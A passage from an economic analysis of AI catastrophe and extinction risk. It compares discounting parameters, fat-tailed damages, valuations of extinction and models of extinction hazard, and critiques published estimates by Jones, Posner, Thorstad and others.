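The benchmark discounting parameters, ρ = 1.1% and θ = 1.35, come from a survey of economists. Three alternative pairs were also used. The carbon prices in the table maximize welfare. The losses come from AI's effect on the climate under weak policy and are measured as a percentage of consumption in a world without AI.

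| Source of ρ and θ | Carbon price per ton in 2025, modest / fast | Climate loss, modest | Climate loss, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of economists | $53 / $36 | 1.6% | 23% |
| Survey of philosophers | $55 / $37 | 1.9% | 25% |
| Stern Review | $118 / $76 | 15% | 418% |
| DICE, 2016 version | $40 / $29 | 0.7% | 9% |

A loss can exceed 100% because fast AI growth makes people many times richer than they would be without AI. Even with Stern's parameters, the climate loss cancels less than half of AI's benefits.

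The damage-elasticity condition helps explain Stern's figure of 418%. With proportional damage and 4% growth, each year's welfare loss counts for about 2.5% less than the last under the benchmark parameters (1.1% + 0.35 × 4%). Stern's θ is 1, so growth adds nothing to this decline. The loss then counts for only 0.1% less each year, so damage centuries away keeps most of its weight.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the damage function matters more than the discount rate, which is clearly right for the carbon price. In the modest scenario, their two alternative damage functions give 2025 prices of $29 and $599, a much wider range than the table's. But the discounting parameters matter more for the climate loss under fast growth, where the alternative damage functions give losses of 22% and 48%, compared with a range of 9% to 418% in the table.

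### An infinity that discounting cannot remove

In all these cases, an infinite total comes either from adding up endless years or from letting consumption fall to exactly zero. Weitzman found that the expected value of extra goods in a single future year can also be infinite if very deep losses are likely enough, even when the probability of zero consumption is zero. Discounting doesn't make this value finite, because infinity multiplied by any positive weight is still infinite.

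Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, illustrates the mechanism in a model without growth or discounting. Warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, so at θ = 2 an extra unit of goods is worth (1 + T)² times as much as normal. He compares two probability distributions for T, each with about a 10% chance of 4.5°C or more. Under the thin-tailed distribution, extreme warming quickly becomes very improbable, and an extra unit is worth 13 times its normal value on average. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of extreme warming falls more slowly than the value of goods rises, so the average is infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up nearly all its income for a slight reduction in warming.

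Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that heavy tails are hard to avoid. He called his result the dismal theorem. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, list its four premises:

- People are averse to risk, in the sense that θ is above zero.
- The growth of consumption between now and the future equals an average plus a random shock, multiplied by a scale factor.
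- Nobody knows the scale factor, and beliefs about it before seeing any data give large values a probability that falls only as a power of their size.
- People have a finite number of observations from which to estimate it.

If the shocks follow a normal distribution and the scale factor is known, deep losses are so improbable that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. Estimating the scale factor from data turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. Let y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's. As y falls toward minus infinity, its probability shrinks as a power of y, while the value of an extra unit, e^(−θy), grows exponentially. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value is infinite. With more data, this happens only at deeper losses, but the expected value is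 still infinite.

Weitzman himself removed the infinity by putting a floor under consumption, below which people die. He tied the floor to the value of a statistical life, the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. If that value is V times a year's consumption, the floor as a fraction of today's consumption is

[1 + (θ − 1)V]^(−1/(θ − 1)).

At θ = 2, the floor is about 1% when V is 100. He thought the loss of civilization might justify a much higher V, and the floor falls to 0.1% when V is 1,000.

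Pindyck also rejects infinite marginal utility. He notes that zero consumption usually means death, and that people put a large but finite value on avoiding death. The next table applies a limit on marginal utility to his example. The value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising once consumption falls to the level in the first column.

| Consumption at which the value stops rising | Average value, thin tail | Average value, heavy tail |
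|---|---|---|
| 17% of normal | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | infinite |

The first row supports Pindyck's claim that a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a heavy one. The lower rows support Weitzman's reply to critics who remove the infinity by imposing a limit. He argued that the result then depends on a number nobody understands well. Raising V from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the heavy-tailed average by almost five and leaves the thin-tailed average unchanged.

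In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) doubts the premises. He points out that a utility function that falls to minus infinity implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. He also shows that the tail must be heavy relative to θ, not just heavy.

Nordhaus examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated how fast their probability shrinks as they get deeper. He measures this with an exponent, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. The exponent is about 4.2 for all large falls and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, though the second figure is very uncertain. He concludes that with an exponent of 3, θ would have to be at least 4 to make the expected value of extra goods infinite. That threshold looks one too high, because his condition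 adds one to the exponent of the probability density, while the exponents he estimates are for the cumulative distribution and already include that addition. The threshold is then the estimated exponent itself. A θ of 1.5 is still safely below it, but the insurance-based estimate of 2.19 is close to the 2.4 for the deepest falls.

National histories may also be a poor guide to a global AI catastrophe. A collapsing country can trade with its neighbors and receive aid, and its people can flee abroad, but no economic record includes a collapse of the whole world. Even if the underlying events have thin tails, the damages may still have heavy ones. Conte and Kelly report that hurricane intensity appears to be thin-tailed, while U.S. hurricane damage is heavy-tailed.

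Nordhaus found that the expected loss from climate change cannot be infinite, because ice-core data suggest that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. AI has no obvious physical limit of this kind, and Nordhaus includes "robotic enslavement" in his list of other possible tail events. An estimate of AI risk therefore has to limit the expected loss by placing a finite value on survival, and it should report results for several such values.

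Nordhaus also observes that the dismal theorem does not include policies. An infinite expected loss doesn't justify spending on a measure that leaves the worst outcomes as likely as before. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, for example, their damage would have no bearing on how much to spend on asteroid defense. The value of an AI safety measure likewise depends on how much it lowers the probability of the worst losses, and that reduction may be even harder to estimate than the probability itself.

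## Extinction as the loss of all future welfare

Treating human extinction as a catastrophe that destroys 100% of output in every later year would leave out most of the loss. A disaster that cuts output takes away some of people's goods, but they keep their lives, their friends, their projects and anything else they value that money doesn't buy. Extinction takes away all of that too. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, adds that an economy can recover from an ordinary catastrophe but not from extinction.

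The choice between counting lost output and counting lost welfare can determine whether the total loss is finite. Take the earlier economy, with output of $100 trillion growing by 2% a year, θ = 1.5 and ρ = 0. Suppose everyone dies today and an analyst counts only the lost output, valuing each unit at what an extra unit would have been worth to people at the time. Each year's loss then counts for 1% less than the last, and the total is $10,000 trillion, whereas the total loss of welfare is infinite.

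### The constant that makes life better than death

The utility function used so far equals zero when consumption is one. If today's consumption is set to one, the function implies that a person living now is no better off than someone who doesn't exist, and that anyone poorer would be better off dead. This didn't affect the earlier sections, because the damage there was the difference in utility between two levels of consumption for living people, and any constant added to both utilities cancels out. Extinction leaves no one alive to consume, so the loss is the whole of u(c) and depends on the constant. The previous section's infinitely bad outcome at zero consumption is a different case, because it describes people who are alive with nothing.

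Economists therefore add a term, ū:

u(c) = ū + (c^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ), or ū + log c when θ = 1.

With today's consumption set to one, ū is the welfare from a year of life at today's income. Economists estimate it from the value of a statistical life. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one death on average. U.S. government agencies use a value of about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a middle-aged person might have left, this is $250,000 a year. *The AI Dilemma*, an online essay that explains a model by the economist Charles Jones to non-economists, cites surveys in which an extra year of life is worth about six times average U.S. consumption. One more unit of consumption adds one unit of welfare at today's income, so ū = 6. (Jones leaves out the −1 in the formula, which makes his ū equal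 to 7 at θ = 2.)

The figure of six is approximate. Average U.S. consumption was about $56,000 in 2023, and $250,000 is about 4.5 times that. The function also gives implausible results at low incomes. At θ = 2 and ū = 6, it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the U.S. average, or about $8,000 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. With log utility, the threshold is about $140. The formula is more reliable for valuing a future in which people are at least as rich as Americans are now than for valuing the lives of the poor.

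### What the future is worth

If the population is constant and consumption per person grows at the rate g, the welfare that extinction would destroy is

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(e^(gt)) dt.

With ū = 6, this gives

- 7/ρ − 1/(ρ + g) at θ = 2,
- 6/ρ + g/ρ² at θ = 1, and
- 4/ρ + 2/(ρ − g/2) at θ = 0.5, if g is less than 2ρ.

The results are in years of today's consumption. The next table uses ρ = 1%.

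| θ | No growth | g = 2% | g = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 600 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 600 | 800 | 2,600 |
| 1.5 | 600 | 700 | 782 |
| 2 | 600 | 667 | 695 |

At θ = 2, a tenfold increase in the growth rate makes the future only 4% more valuable, because a year of life is already worth 6 and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Most of the value comes from being alive at all. Log utility has no upper limit, so rapid growth more than triples the total. At θ = 0.5, the part of welfare that depends on income grows at half the rate of consumption, so consumption growth of 2% a year or more offsets the 1% discount rate and makes the total infinite.

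Faster growth therefore raises the loss from extinction even when θ is above one, where it lowers the loss from proportional damage.

If ρ is zero, the total is infinite for every value of θ in the table. The value of θ affects only how fast the total grows, as these figures for g = 2% show.

| Years counted | θ = 2 | θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 657 | 700 | 744 |
| 1,000 | 6,950 | 16,000 | 4.4 million |

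Very rich people would barely notice losing a tenth of their income, but they would still lose a great deal by dying. At θ = 2, every future year is worth at least 6, so the total grows without limit as more years are counted.

Growiec and Prettner give ρ > (1 − θ)g as a condition for total welfare to be finite when AI is safe and humanity survives. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. At θ = 2, a ρ of zero meets it, yet total welfare is infinite because their utility function levels off at a positive value. When θ is one or more, either ρ must also be positive or something else, such as a constant extinction hazard from other causes, must limit how long humanity is likely to last.

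A small positive ρ makes the total finite, and its value largely determines how big the total is. At θ = 2 and g = 2%, the future is worth 667 years of consumption if ρ is 1%, 1,360 if it is 0.5% and about 6,950 if it is 0.1%. With log utility, lowering ρ from 1% to 0.1% raises the total from 800 to 26,000 years. If the goal is total welfare and ρ is 1%, population growth of 0.5% a year doubles the total at θ = 2, and growth of 1% makes it infinite.

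### Counting only people now alive

Jones avoids the infinite total by leaving out future generations. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he asks how much they should pay to lower the risk. He argues informally that if avoiding one death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. He also notes that the country gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

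In his model, a person with income y spends x on reducing the risk, consumes the rest and maximizes

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V.

Here δ(x) is the probability that AI causes extinction at the end of the period, V is the welfare from the rest of the person's life if it doesn't, and β is the discount factor for the period. The best level of spending satisfies the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

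The left side is the welfare lost by consuming one unit less. The right side is the resulting fall in the probability of extinction, multiplied by the discounted value of the life at stake. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = η · δ · βV / (u′(c) · c),

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones gets the last factor by dividing $10 million by annual consumption of $56,000, so the remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

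The full calculation assumes that the danger comes in ten years. By then, someone who is 40 today will have 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones cuts the value of life by a quarter, to 135 years of consumption. He also applies a discount factor of 0.99 a year, equivalent to a ρ of about 1%, which reduces the value to about 122. The total would be finite even if ρ were zero, because everyone counted will die within several decades anyway.

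Jones's baseline has a 1% risk of extinction, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the risk to 0.75%. At θ = 2, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about a third of them.

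Jones gives future generations some weight by adding a term for their welfare to V. He tries a single future generation, as large as today's population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average person now, because newborns have their whole lives ahead of them. Adding this generation roughly triples the value at stake, from 180 to 540 years of consumption per person now alive, which is not far below the 667 years that the whole future is worth at ρ = 1%. The baseline recommendation rises to 29.5% of GDP and the average across simulations to 18.4%. If every future generation counted and ρ were zero, the added term would be infinite. The first-order condition would then have no solution, since any reduction in the risk would justify giving up more consumption, however little was left.

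### A problem with the recommended spending

The recommended shares seem too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only 0.6 years of GDP if a life is worth 180 years of consumption and, as the model assumes, GDP equals consumption. Jones appears to have mixed units, measuring spending as a share of income over ten years but the value of life in single years of income.

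Using the same unit for both divides the benefit by ten. In the formula, this has the same effect as cutting the starting risk from 1% to 0.1%, and Jones notes that at 0.1% the best amount to spend is zero. So the best amount is also zero in the corrected baseline, and would be in most of the simulations.

Larger risks still justify large sums. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the entire 5% risk fell within the decade, optimal spending in the corrected model would be 8.3% of GDP a year. With a 1% risk and one future generation included, it would be about 5%. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. In the corrected model, even that amount is justified only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%, future people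 are given some weight, or the risk can be reduced more cheaply than the baseline assumes.

### Whether extinction is the sum of individual deaths

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones has to assume that the loss from ending all human life equals the sum of the losses from each person's death. She compares this with U.S. spending on asteroid defense. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion of spending reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the U.S. population over ten years by 12 in a million. That is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

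Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge. Governments also have a reason to leave the spending to others, because deflecting an asteroid protects every country. The budget is therefore weak evidence of what people think survival is worth. In a survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense at all.

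Extinction could also be much worse than the sum of the deaths. The Australian Treasury lecture contrasts two views that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists, so people who are never born lose nothing and Jones's baseline counts the whole loss. On the total view, the loss also includes the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed, so the baseline omits nearly all of it.

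In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. He adds that some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent concentration of economic and political power, might kill nobody. An analyst couldn't simply subtract ū in such cases, because people would still be alive, and would have to estimate how much of their welfare they had lost.

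Lashkari doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. He puts U.S. investment in AI at about 1% of GDP. Jones's baseline calls for spending nearly 16 times that amount on making AI safe.

His slides also contain evidence about θ that matters more for the value of the whole future than for Jones's result. Under the utility function with ū, a 1% rise in consumption raises the value of a year of life by

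θ + u′(c) · c / u(c) percent.

The second term is about 0.17 when a year of life is worth six times consumption. In studies that Lashkari cites, the value of a statistical life rises by only 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%, which implies a θ between about 0.3 and 0.8. At ρ = 1%, the future would have infinite value once growth reached 1.4% a year (for θ = 0.3) or 5% a year (for θ = 0.8).

Most of the British estimates of θ in the section on growing output are above one. The two kinds of evidence conflict, and a single constant θ may not describe both how people trade money for safety and how quickly extra goods lose value. Jones's choice of θ = 2 implies that the value of life rises by about 2.2% for each 1% rise in income, more than twice the top of Lashkari's range. This has little effect on Jones's result, because he sets the value of remaining life directly. An estimate that includes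 the whole future has to derive the value of later lives from θ, so it should include results for θ both above and below one.

### Putting a price on extinction

Some estimates value extinction in dollars instead of calculating the lost welfare. The best known comes from the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whose 2004 book *Catastrophe* put the cost at $600 trillion. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner counted 6 billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000.

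That value is far below the few million dollars Posner accepted for ordinary risks. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The End of the World As We Know It?*, he argued that people value their lives less as the risk becomes more remote, until they ignore it. He therefore cut the value of a life about a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. Parson finds none of the arguments for this cut persuasive. Even with a constant value of life, people pay proportionally less for protection against smaller risks, and Posner's cut reduces that amount further. People also tend to overestimate small risks they especially dread.

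The cut has the odd result that an asteroid strike killing 1.5 billion people costs $3,000 trillion, five times as much as one that kills everybody. The smaller strike is more likely, so Posner valued each life at $2 million. Even by his own rule, his figure for extinction doesn't fit AI, because current estimates of extinction risk from AI are often 1% or more, far above one in a million. He meant the figure for very large asteroids and a hypothetical particle-accelerator accident, and thought superintelligent machines would need decades of further science to become a real threat. At $2 million per life, the loss of the 12 billion lives he counted would cost $24,000 trillion.

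Posner's $600 trillion figure is still in use. In the economic appendix to a playbook on losing control of AI, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) average it with total world wealth of $487 trillion, and apply the result, $543.5 trillion, to four scenarios from other publications in which AI causes human extinction. They include wealth because all of it would be lost if humanity died out. But wealth measures what people's assets are worth to them, not what their lives are worth, and it excludes most of what they would earn from future work. Averaging it with Posner's figure therefore doesn't give the value of either lives or property.

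The result is less than five years of world output, which the same appendix puts at $111.3 trillion a year. It is only about 38 times the $14.4 trillion that Stix and colleagues assign to an engineered pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, which killed about one person in a thousand.

The next table compares these figures with the welfare estimates, using annual world consumption of $100 trillion for the two rows that need it.

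| Estimate | Cost of extinction | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| World wealth | $487 trillion | Lives, most future earnings, future people |
| Stix and colleagues | $543.5 trillion | Most of what either of its two components leaves out |
| Posner | $600 trillion | About 99% of the usual value of a life, and all but 6 billion future people |
| U.S. population at $10 million each | $3,400 trillion | Everyone outside the United States, future people |
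| Everyone alive, at 180 years of consumption each | $18,000 trillion | Future people |
| Whole future at θ = 2, g = 2%, ρ = 1% | $66,700 trillion | Nearly all welfare more than 500 years away |

The expected loss from a 1% chance of immediate extinction is $5.4 trillion with the playbook's figure, $180 trillion if everyone alive counts at the value Jones uses, and $667 trillion if all future welfare counts at ρ = 1%.

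Valuing every future life equally can also produce a finite figure if the analyst assumes a number of future lives. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a total of $150 quintillion, with all present and future lives priced at $50,000 each. That total implies about 3 quadrillion people and is 250,000 times Posner's figure, which uses the same price per life. An analyst who expected humanity to last twice as long at the same population would get about twice the total.

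## Survival risk as a discount factor, known and uncertain

Most of the totals so far assumed that nothing else would end humanity first. If a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might do so, later losses count for less, because there may be nobody left to suffer them. A constant extinction hazard m then acts like extra time preference, as noted earlier, and expected welfare is

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · e^(−mt) · u(c(t)) dt = ∫₀^∞ e^(−(ρ + m)t) · u(c(t)) dt.

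The weight on future welfare here depends only on the sum of the rate of pure time preference, ρ, and the hazard rate, m. A planner who rejects pure time preference but expects a hazard of 0.1% a year gives the future exactly the same weight as a planner who expects no hazard and sets ρ to 0.1%.

The Stern Review's annual extinction risk of 0.1% implies that humanity has an e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, chance of surviving a century. The chance of extinction is therefore about 9.5% per century, and humanity lasts another 1,000 years on average.

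Even this hazard makes some infinite totals finite. With ρ at zero, the hazard gives the same results as ρ = 0.1% did earlier: $3.9 trillion for one-year catastrophes if growth stops after a century, and about 6,950 years of consumption for extinction today at θ = 2 and 2% growth.

Growth can still exceed the hazard rate. The next table assumes that consumption per person never falls and that total welfare matters, so population growth (at rate n) counts.

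| Loss | Finite if | With ρ = 0 and m = 0.1%, infinite if |
|---|---|---|
| All future welfare, θ of one or more | ρ + m > n | population grows by 0.1% a year or more |
| All future welfare, θ below one | ρ + m > n + (1 − θ)g | at θ = 0.7 and constant population, consumption grows by 0.33% or more |
| A fixed share of each year's consumption | ρ + m + (θ − 1)g > n | at θ = 1.5 and g = 2%, population grows by 1.1% or more |

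Even 0.1% annual growth would multiply the population by 22,000 over 10,000 years, so the first condition is likely to hold in the very long run. A few centuries of faster growth could still make the finite total much larger.

### Two mistakes with the hazard

Since m and ρ have the same effect, an analyst can easily count the hazard twice. Stern's 0.1% allowance for extinction already covers AI, so someone who adopts it as ρ and also includes the same hazard in S(t) discounts at 0.2%. In the example with θ = 2, this double counting reduces the value of the future from 6,950 years of consumption to 3,450.

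Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, avoid this by splitting the risk. Their ρ combines pure time preference with natural and unavoidable risks, while S(t) contains only the hazard that people create and policy can change. They cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of ending humanity. If that is right, nearly all of Stern's 0.1% belongs in S(t).

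The other mistake is to hold the hazard fixed when the policy under study changes it. Suppose a safety program permanently halves the hazard, from 0.1% to 0.05%. An analyst with 0.1% built into the discount rate might multiply each year's fall in the extinction probability by the value of the future at the old rate, which gives a benefit of about 3,500 years of consumption. But the program also lowers the hazard in later years, so survivors can expect a longer future. Recalculating the whole integral with the lower hazard gives about 7,000 years. For a permanent cut by a fraction f, the fixed-rate method gives roughly 1 − f of the true benefit, so the error grows with the size of the cut.

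### The Paradox of Doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner derive discounting entirely from the risk of death. Each person has the same yearly chance μ of dying at every age, and humanity has a constant yearly chance m of extinction. (They write M for m, and m for μ.) A selfish person, who doesn't care whether they die individually or along with everyone else, gives each further year (1 − m)(1 − μ) times the weight of the year before.

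The difference between the yearly risk that everybody dies, m, and the yearly risk of individual death, μ, matters to someone who cares about their descendants. With a birth rate of b, the yearly factor for a family is (1 − m)(1 − μ)(1 + b). If births exactly replace individual deaths, this reduces to 1 − m, because children can make up for those deaths but not for the death of everybody. The same factor applies to society as a whole in the long run.

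Growiec and Prettner concede in a footnote that a very low extinction risk can violate their condition for a finite total, (1 − m)(1 + n) < 1, but they expect other reasons for discounting to restore it. That's little help to a planner who has rejected pure time preference. If the planner cares about average rather than total welfare, n drops out and any positive constant hazard satisfies the condition.

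The paradox is that when people come to believe m is higher than they had thought, they discount the future more, which makes long-term investments less attractive, including investments in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why societies neglect extinction risks. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk.

This seems weak as a psychological explanation. Growiec and Prettner report that macroeconomic models typically use discount rates of about 5% a year, and that experiments on individuals find an average of about 33%. At 5%, a tenfold increase in the believed annual risk of extinction, from 0.1% to 1%, lowers the value of a steady future by only 15%.

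The exception is also very broad, since almost anyone who pays for prevention expects it to work. Whether the paradox applies to prevention itself depends on how the measure changes the hazard. The next table shows the value of four measures, in years of present welfare, assuming every year of human survival is equally good.

| Measure | ρ = 0, m = 0.1% | ρ = 0, m = 1% | ρ = 1%, m = 0.1% | ρ = 1%, m = 1% |
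|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the hazard for one year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Halve it permanently | 1,000 | 100 | 4.3 | 16.7 |
| Cut it by 0.05 percentage points for one year | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Cut it by 0.05 points permanently | 1,000 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

The claim holds for measures that remove a fixed number of percentage points of risk, which are worth less in a more dangerous world because the future they protect is likely to be shorter. It also holds for a permanent halving of the hazard if ρ is zero. But a one-year halving is worth half a year at either hazard when ρ is zero, and with a ρ of 1% both kinds of halving are worth more at the higher hazard. There is then ten times as much risk to remove, while the value of the future is not much lower because pure time preference has already reduced it.

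Most people have some time preference, and there are probably more ways to reduce a large risk cheaply than a small one. Acknowledging the danger may therefore strengthen the case for prevention more often than Growiec and Prettner suggest. Their argument is stronger for measures that take decades to work, since a high risk in the meantime makes it less likely that anyone will benefit.

### What one century of safety is worth

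The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that the expected value of preventing a near-term existential catastrophe can be proportional to humanity's entire long-term potential. David Thorstad, also a philosopher, shows in *High risk, low reward* that this value can be modest if existential risk never goes away.

His simplest model gives each century the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, h. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/h. A measure that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the probability of survival by f · h. Its value is therefore

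f · h · v/h = f · v.

Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century, and removing a tenth of it is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. When the risk is higher, removing a given fraction of it prevents more risk but protects a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly. This is the same result as in the first row of the table above, with centuries in place of years.

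The result depends on v staying constant. If the value of a century grows linearly with the number of centuries elapsed, a 10% cut in risk is worth half a century when h is 20% and 50 centuries when h is 0.2%. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 and 49,950 centuries. With exponential growth, the value is infinite once each century is worth at least 1/(1 − h) times the last, which is Growiec and Prettner's condition in another form. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible, and points out that a millionfold increase in wealth doesn't make anyone a million times better off. The utility function used for extinction also implies this at θ = 2, so only population growth could make later centuries much more valuable.

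The main reply is that the risk may fall. Humanity may be living through what Carl Sagan called a time of perils, with new technologies it hasn't yet learned to control. Thorstad models this as a risk of 20% a century for a limited period, followed by a much lower risk. The table shows the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
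|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with one who has the same chance each day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

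Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, growing wealth or space settlement would make humanity safe soon enough. He does not examine the argument that AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This omission matters for estimates of AI catastrophe because AI could create the danger and also bring the later safety.

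He also suggests that people who want to give the far future less weight could rely on high extinction risk instead of pure time preference. But an extinction risk of 20% a century is equivalent to a discount rate of only 0.22% a year. That rate greatly reduces the weight of losses several thousand years away but hardly affects those in the next few decades.

### A hazard that falls toward zero

If the hazard changes over time, the probability of surviving forever is

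S(∞) = e^(−∫₀^∞ m(t) dt).

Humanity's chance of surviving forever is positive only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite number. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year has an infinite sum, so extinction is eventually certain. If the hazard starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the sum is 0.144 and humanity has an 87% chance of lasting forever. A hazard that falls toward zero too slowly still makes extinction certain. For example, if the hazard t years from now is 0.1% divided by 1 + t/100, it also halves in the first century, but its sum is infinite.

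Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why the hazard might fall quickly enough. Technology, A, grows at rate g and determines maximum consumption. A planner chooses the share x of this maximum that people consume and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning dangerous products. The hazard is proportional to A^α · x^β, with β greater than both α and one. New technology therefore raises the hazard if x stays the same, but society can always lower it by devoting all the gains from growth to safety.

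At first, people are poor and the planner gives up nothing, so the hazard rises. Later, the planner gives up consumption until

β · m · V = c^(1−θ),

where V is the expected value of the rest of the future. The left side is the benefit of a small proportional cut in consumption, through its effect on the hazard, and the right side is its cost in welfare. If θ is above one, the cost shrinks as people get richer, while V levels off. The hazard must then fall to keep the two sides equal. In the long run it falls at the rate

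(β − α)(θ − 1)g / (β + θ − 1).

With α = 1, β = 2, θ = 1.5 and g = 2%, the hazard falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years, while consumption still grows by 0.8% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from a hazard of about 0.1% today, chosen to match Stern's. In their simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding a man-made existential catastrophe forever. The chance is zero if θ is one or less.

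That 65% is an illustration rather than a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the simulation's parameters partly to make the rise and fall of the hazard easy to see. The simulation also assumes that at every date governments choose the best policy for a planner whose ρ is 2%. Thorstad, criticizing an earlier version, objected that safety is a global public good, so each country will leave too much of it to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their conclusions about growth. Thorstad also objected that consumption, rather than technology, drove the risk. That objection applies less to the newer model, in which technology raises the hazard directly.

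In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases the risk from developing new technology if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Growth beyond a certain speed can then make survival less likely.

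If ρ is zero, even a tiny chance of permanent safety makes the expected loss diverge again. If humanity has a 65% chance of lasting forever, every further century adds at least 65 expected years of human existence, and their total welfare is infinite. With a 0.001% chance, each century adds at least a third of a day, and the total is still infinite. Thorstad's limit also no longer holds, because any reduction in this year's risk protects an infinite expected future. Comparing policies would then require something like the method in Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which assigns infinite numbers of different sizes to such totals.

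Natural disasters could keep the expected length of the future finite. At a natural hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year, a 65% chance of escaping man-made catastrophe gives an expected future of at least 570,000 years. That is hundreds of times longer than under a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, and it would be longer still if people learned to prevent natural disasters too.

### A hazard that nobody knows

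The hazard need not fall for distant survival to become much more likely. It is enough that nobody knows what it is. Suppose the true hazard is constant but could be anything from zero to 0.2% a year, with every value equally likely. The average is still 0.1%. Writing a for the upper limit of 0.2%, the probability of surviving to time t is the average of e^(−mt) over all the possible hazards:

S(t) = (1/a) ∫₀^a e^(−mt) dm = (1 − e^(−at)) / (at).

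After 10,000 years, a × t is 20 and e^(−20) is negligible, so the survival probability is 1/20, or 5%. With a known annual hazard of 0.1%, the probability is e^(−10), or about 0.005%.

| Years from now | Survival, known hazard of 0.1% | Survival, uncertain hazard | Average hazard if humanity is still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.6% | 0.097% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 43.2% | 0.069% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 5% | 0.010% |
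| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.5% | 0.001% |

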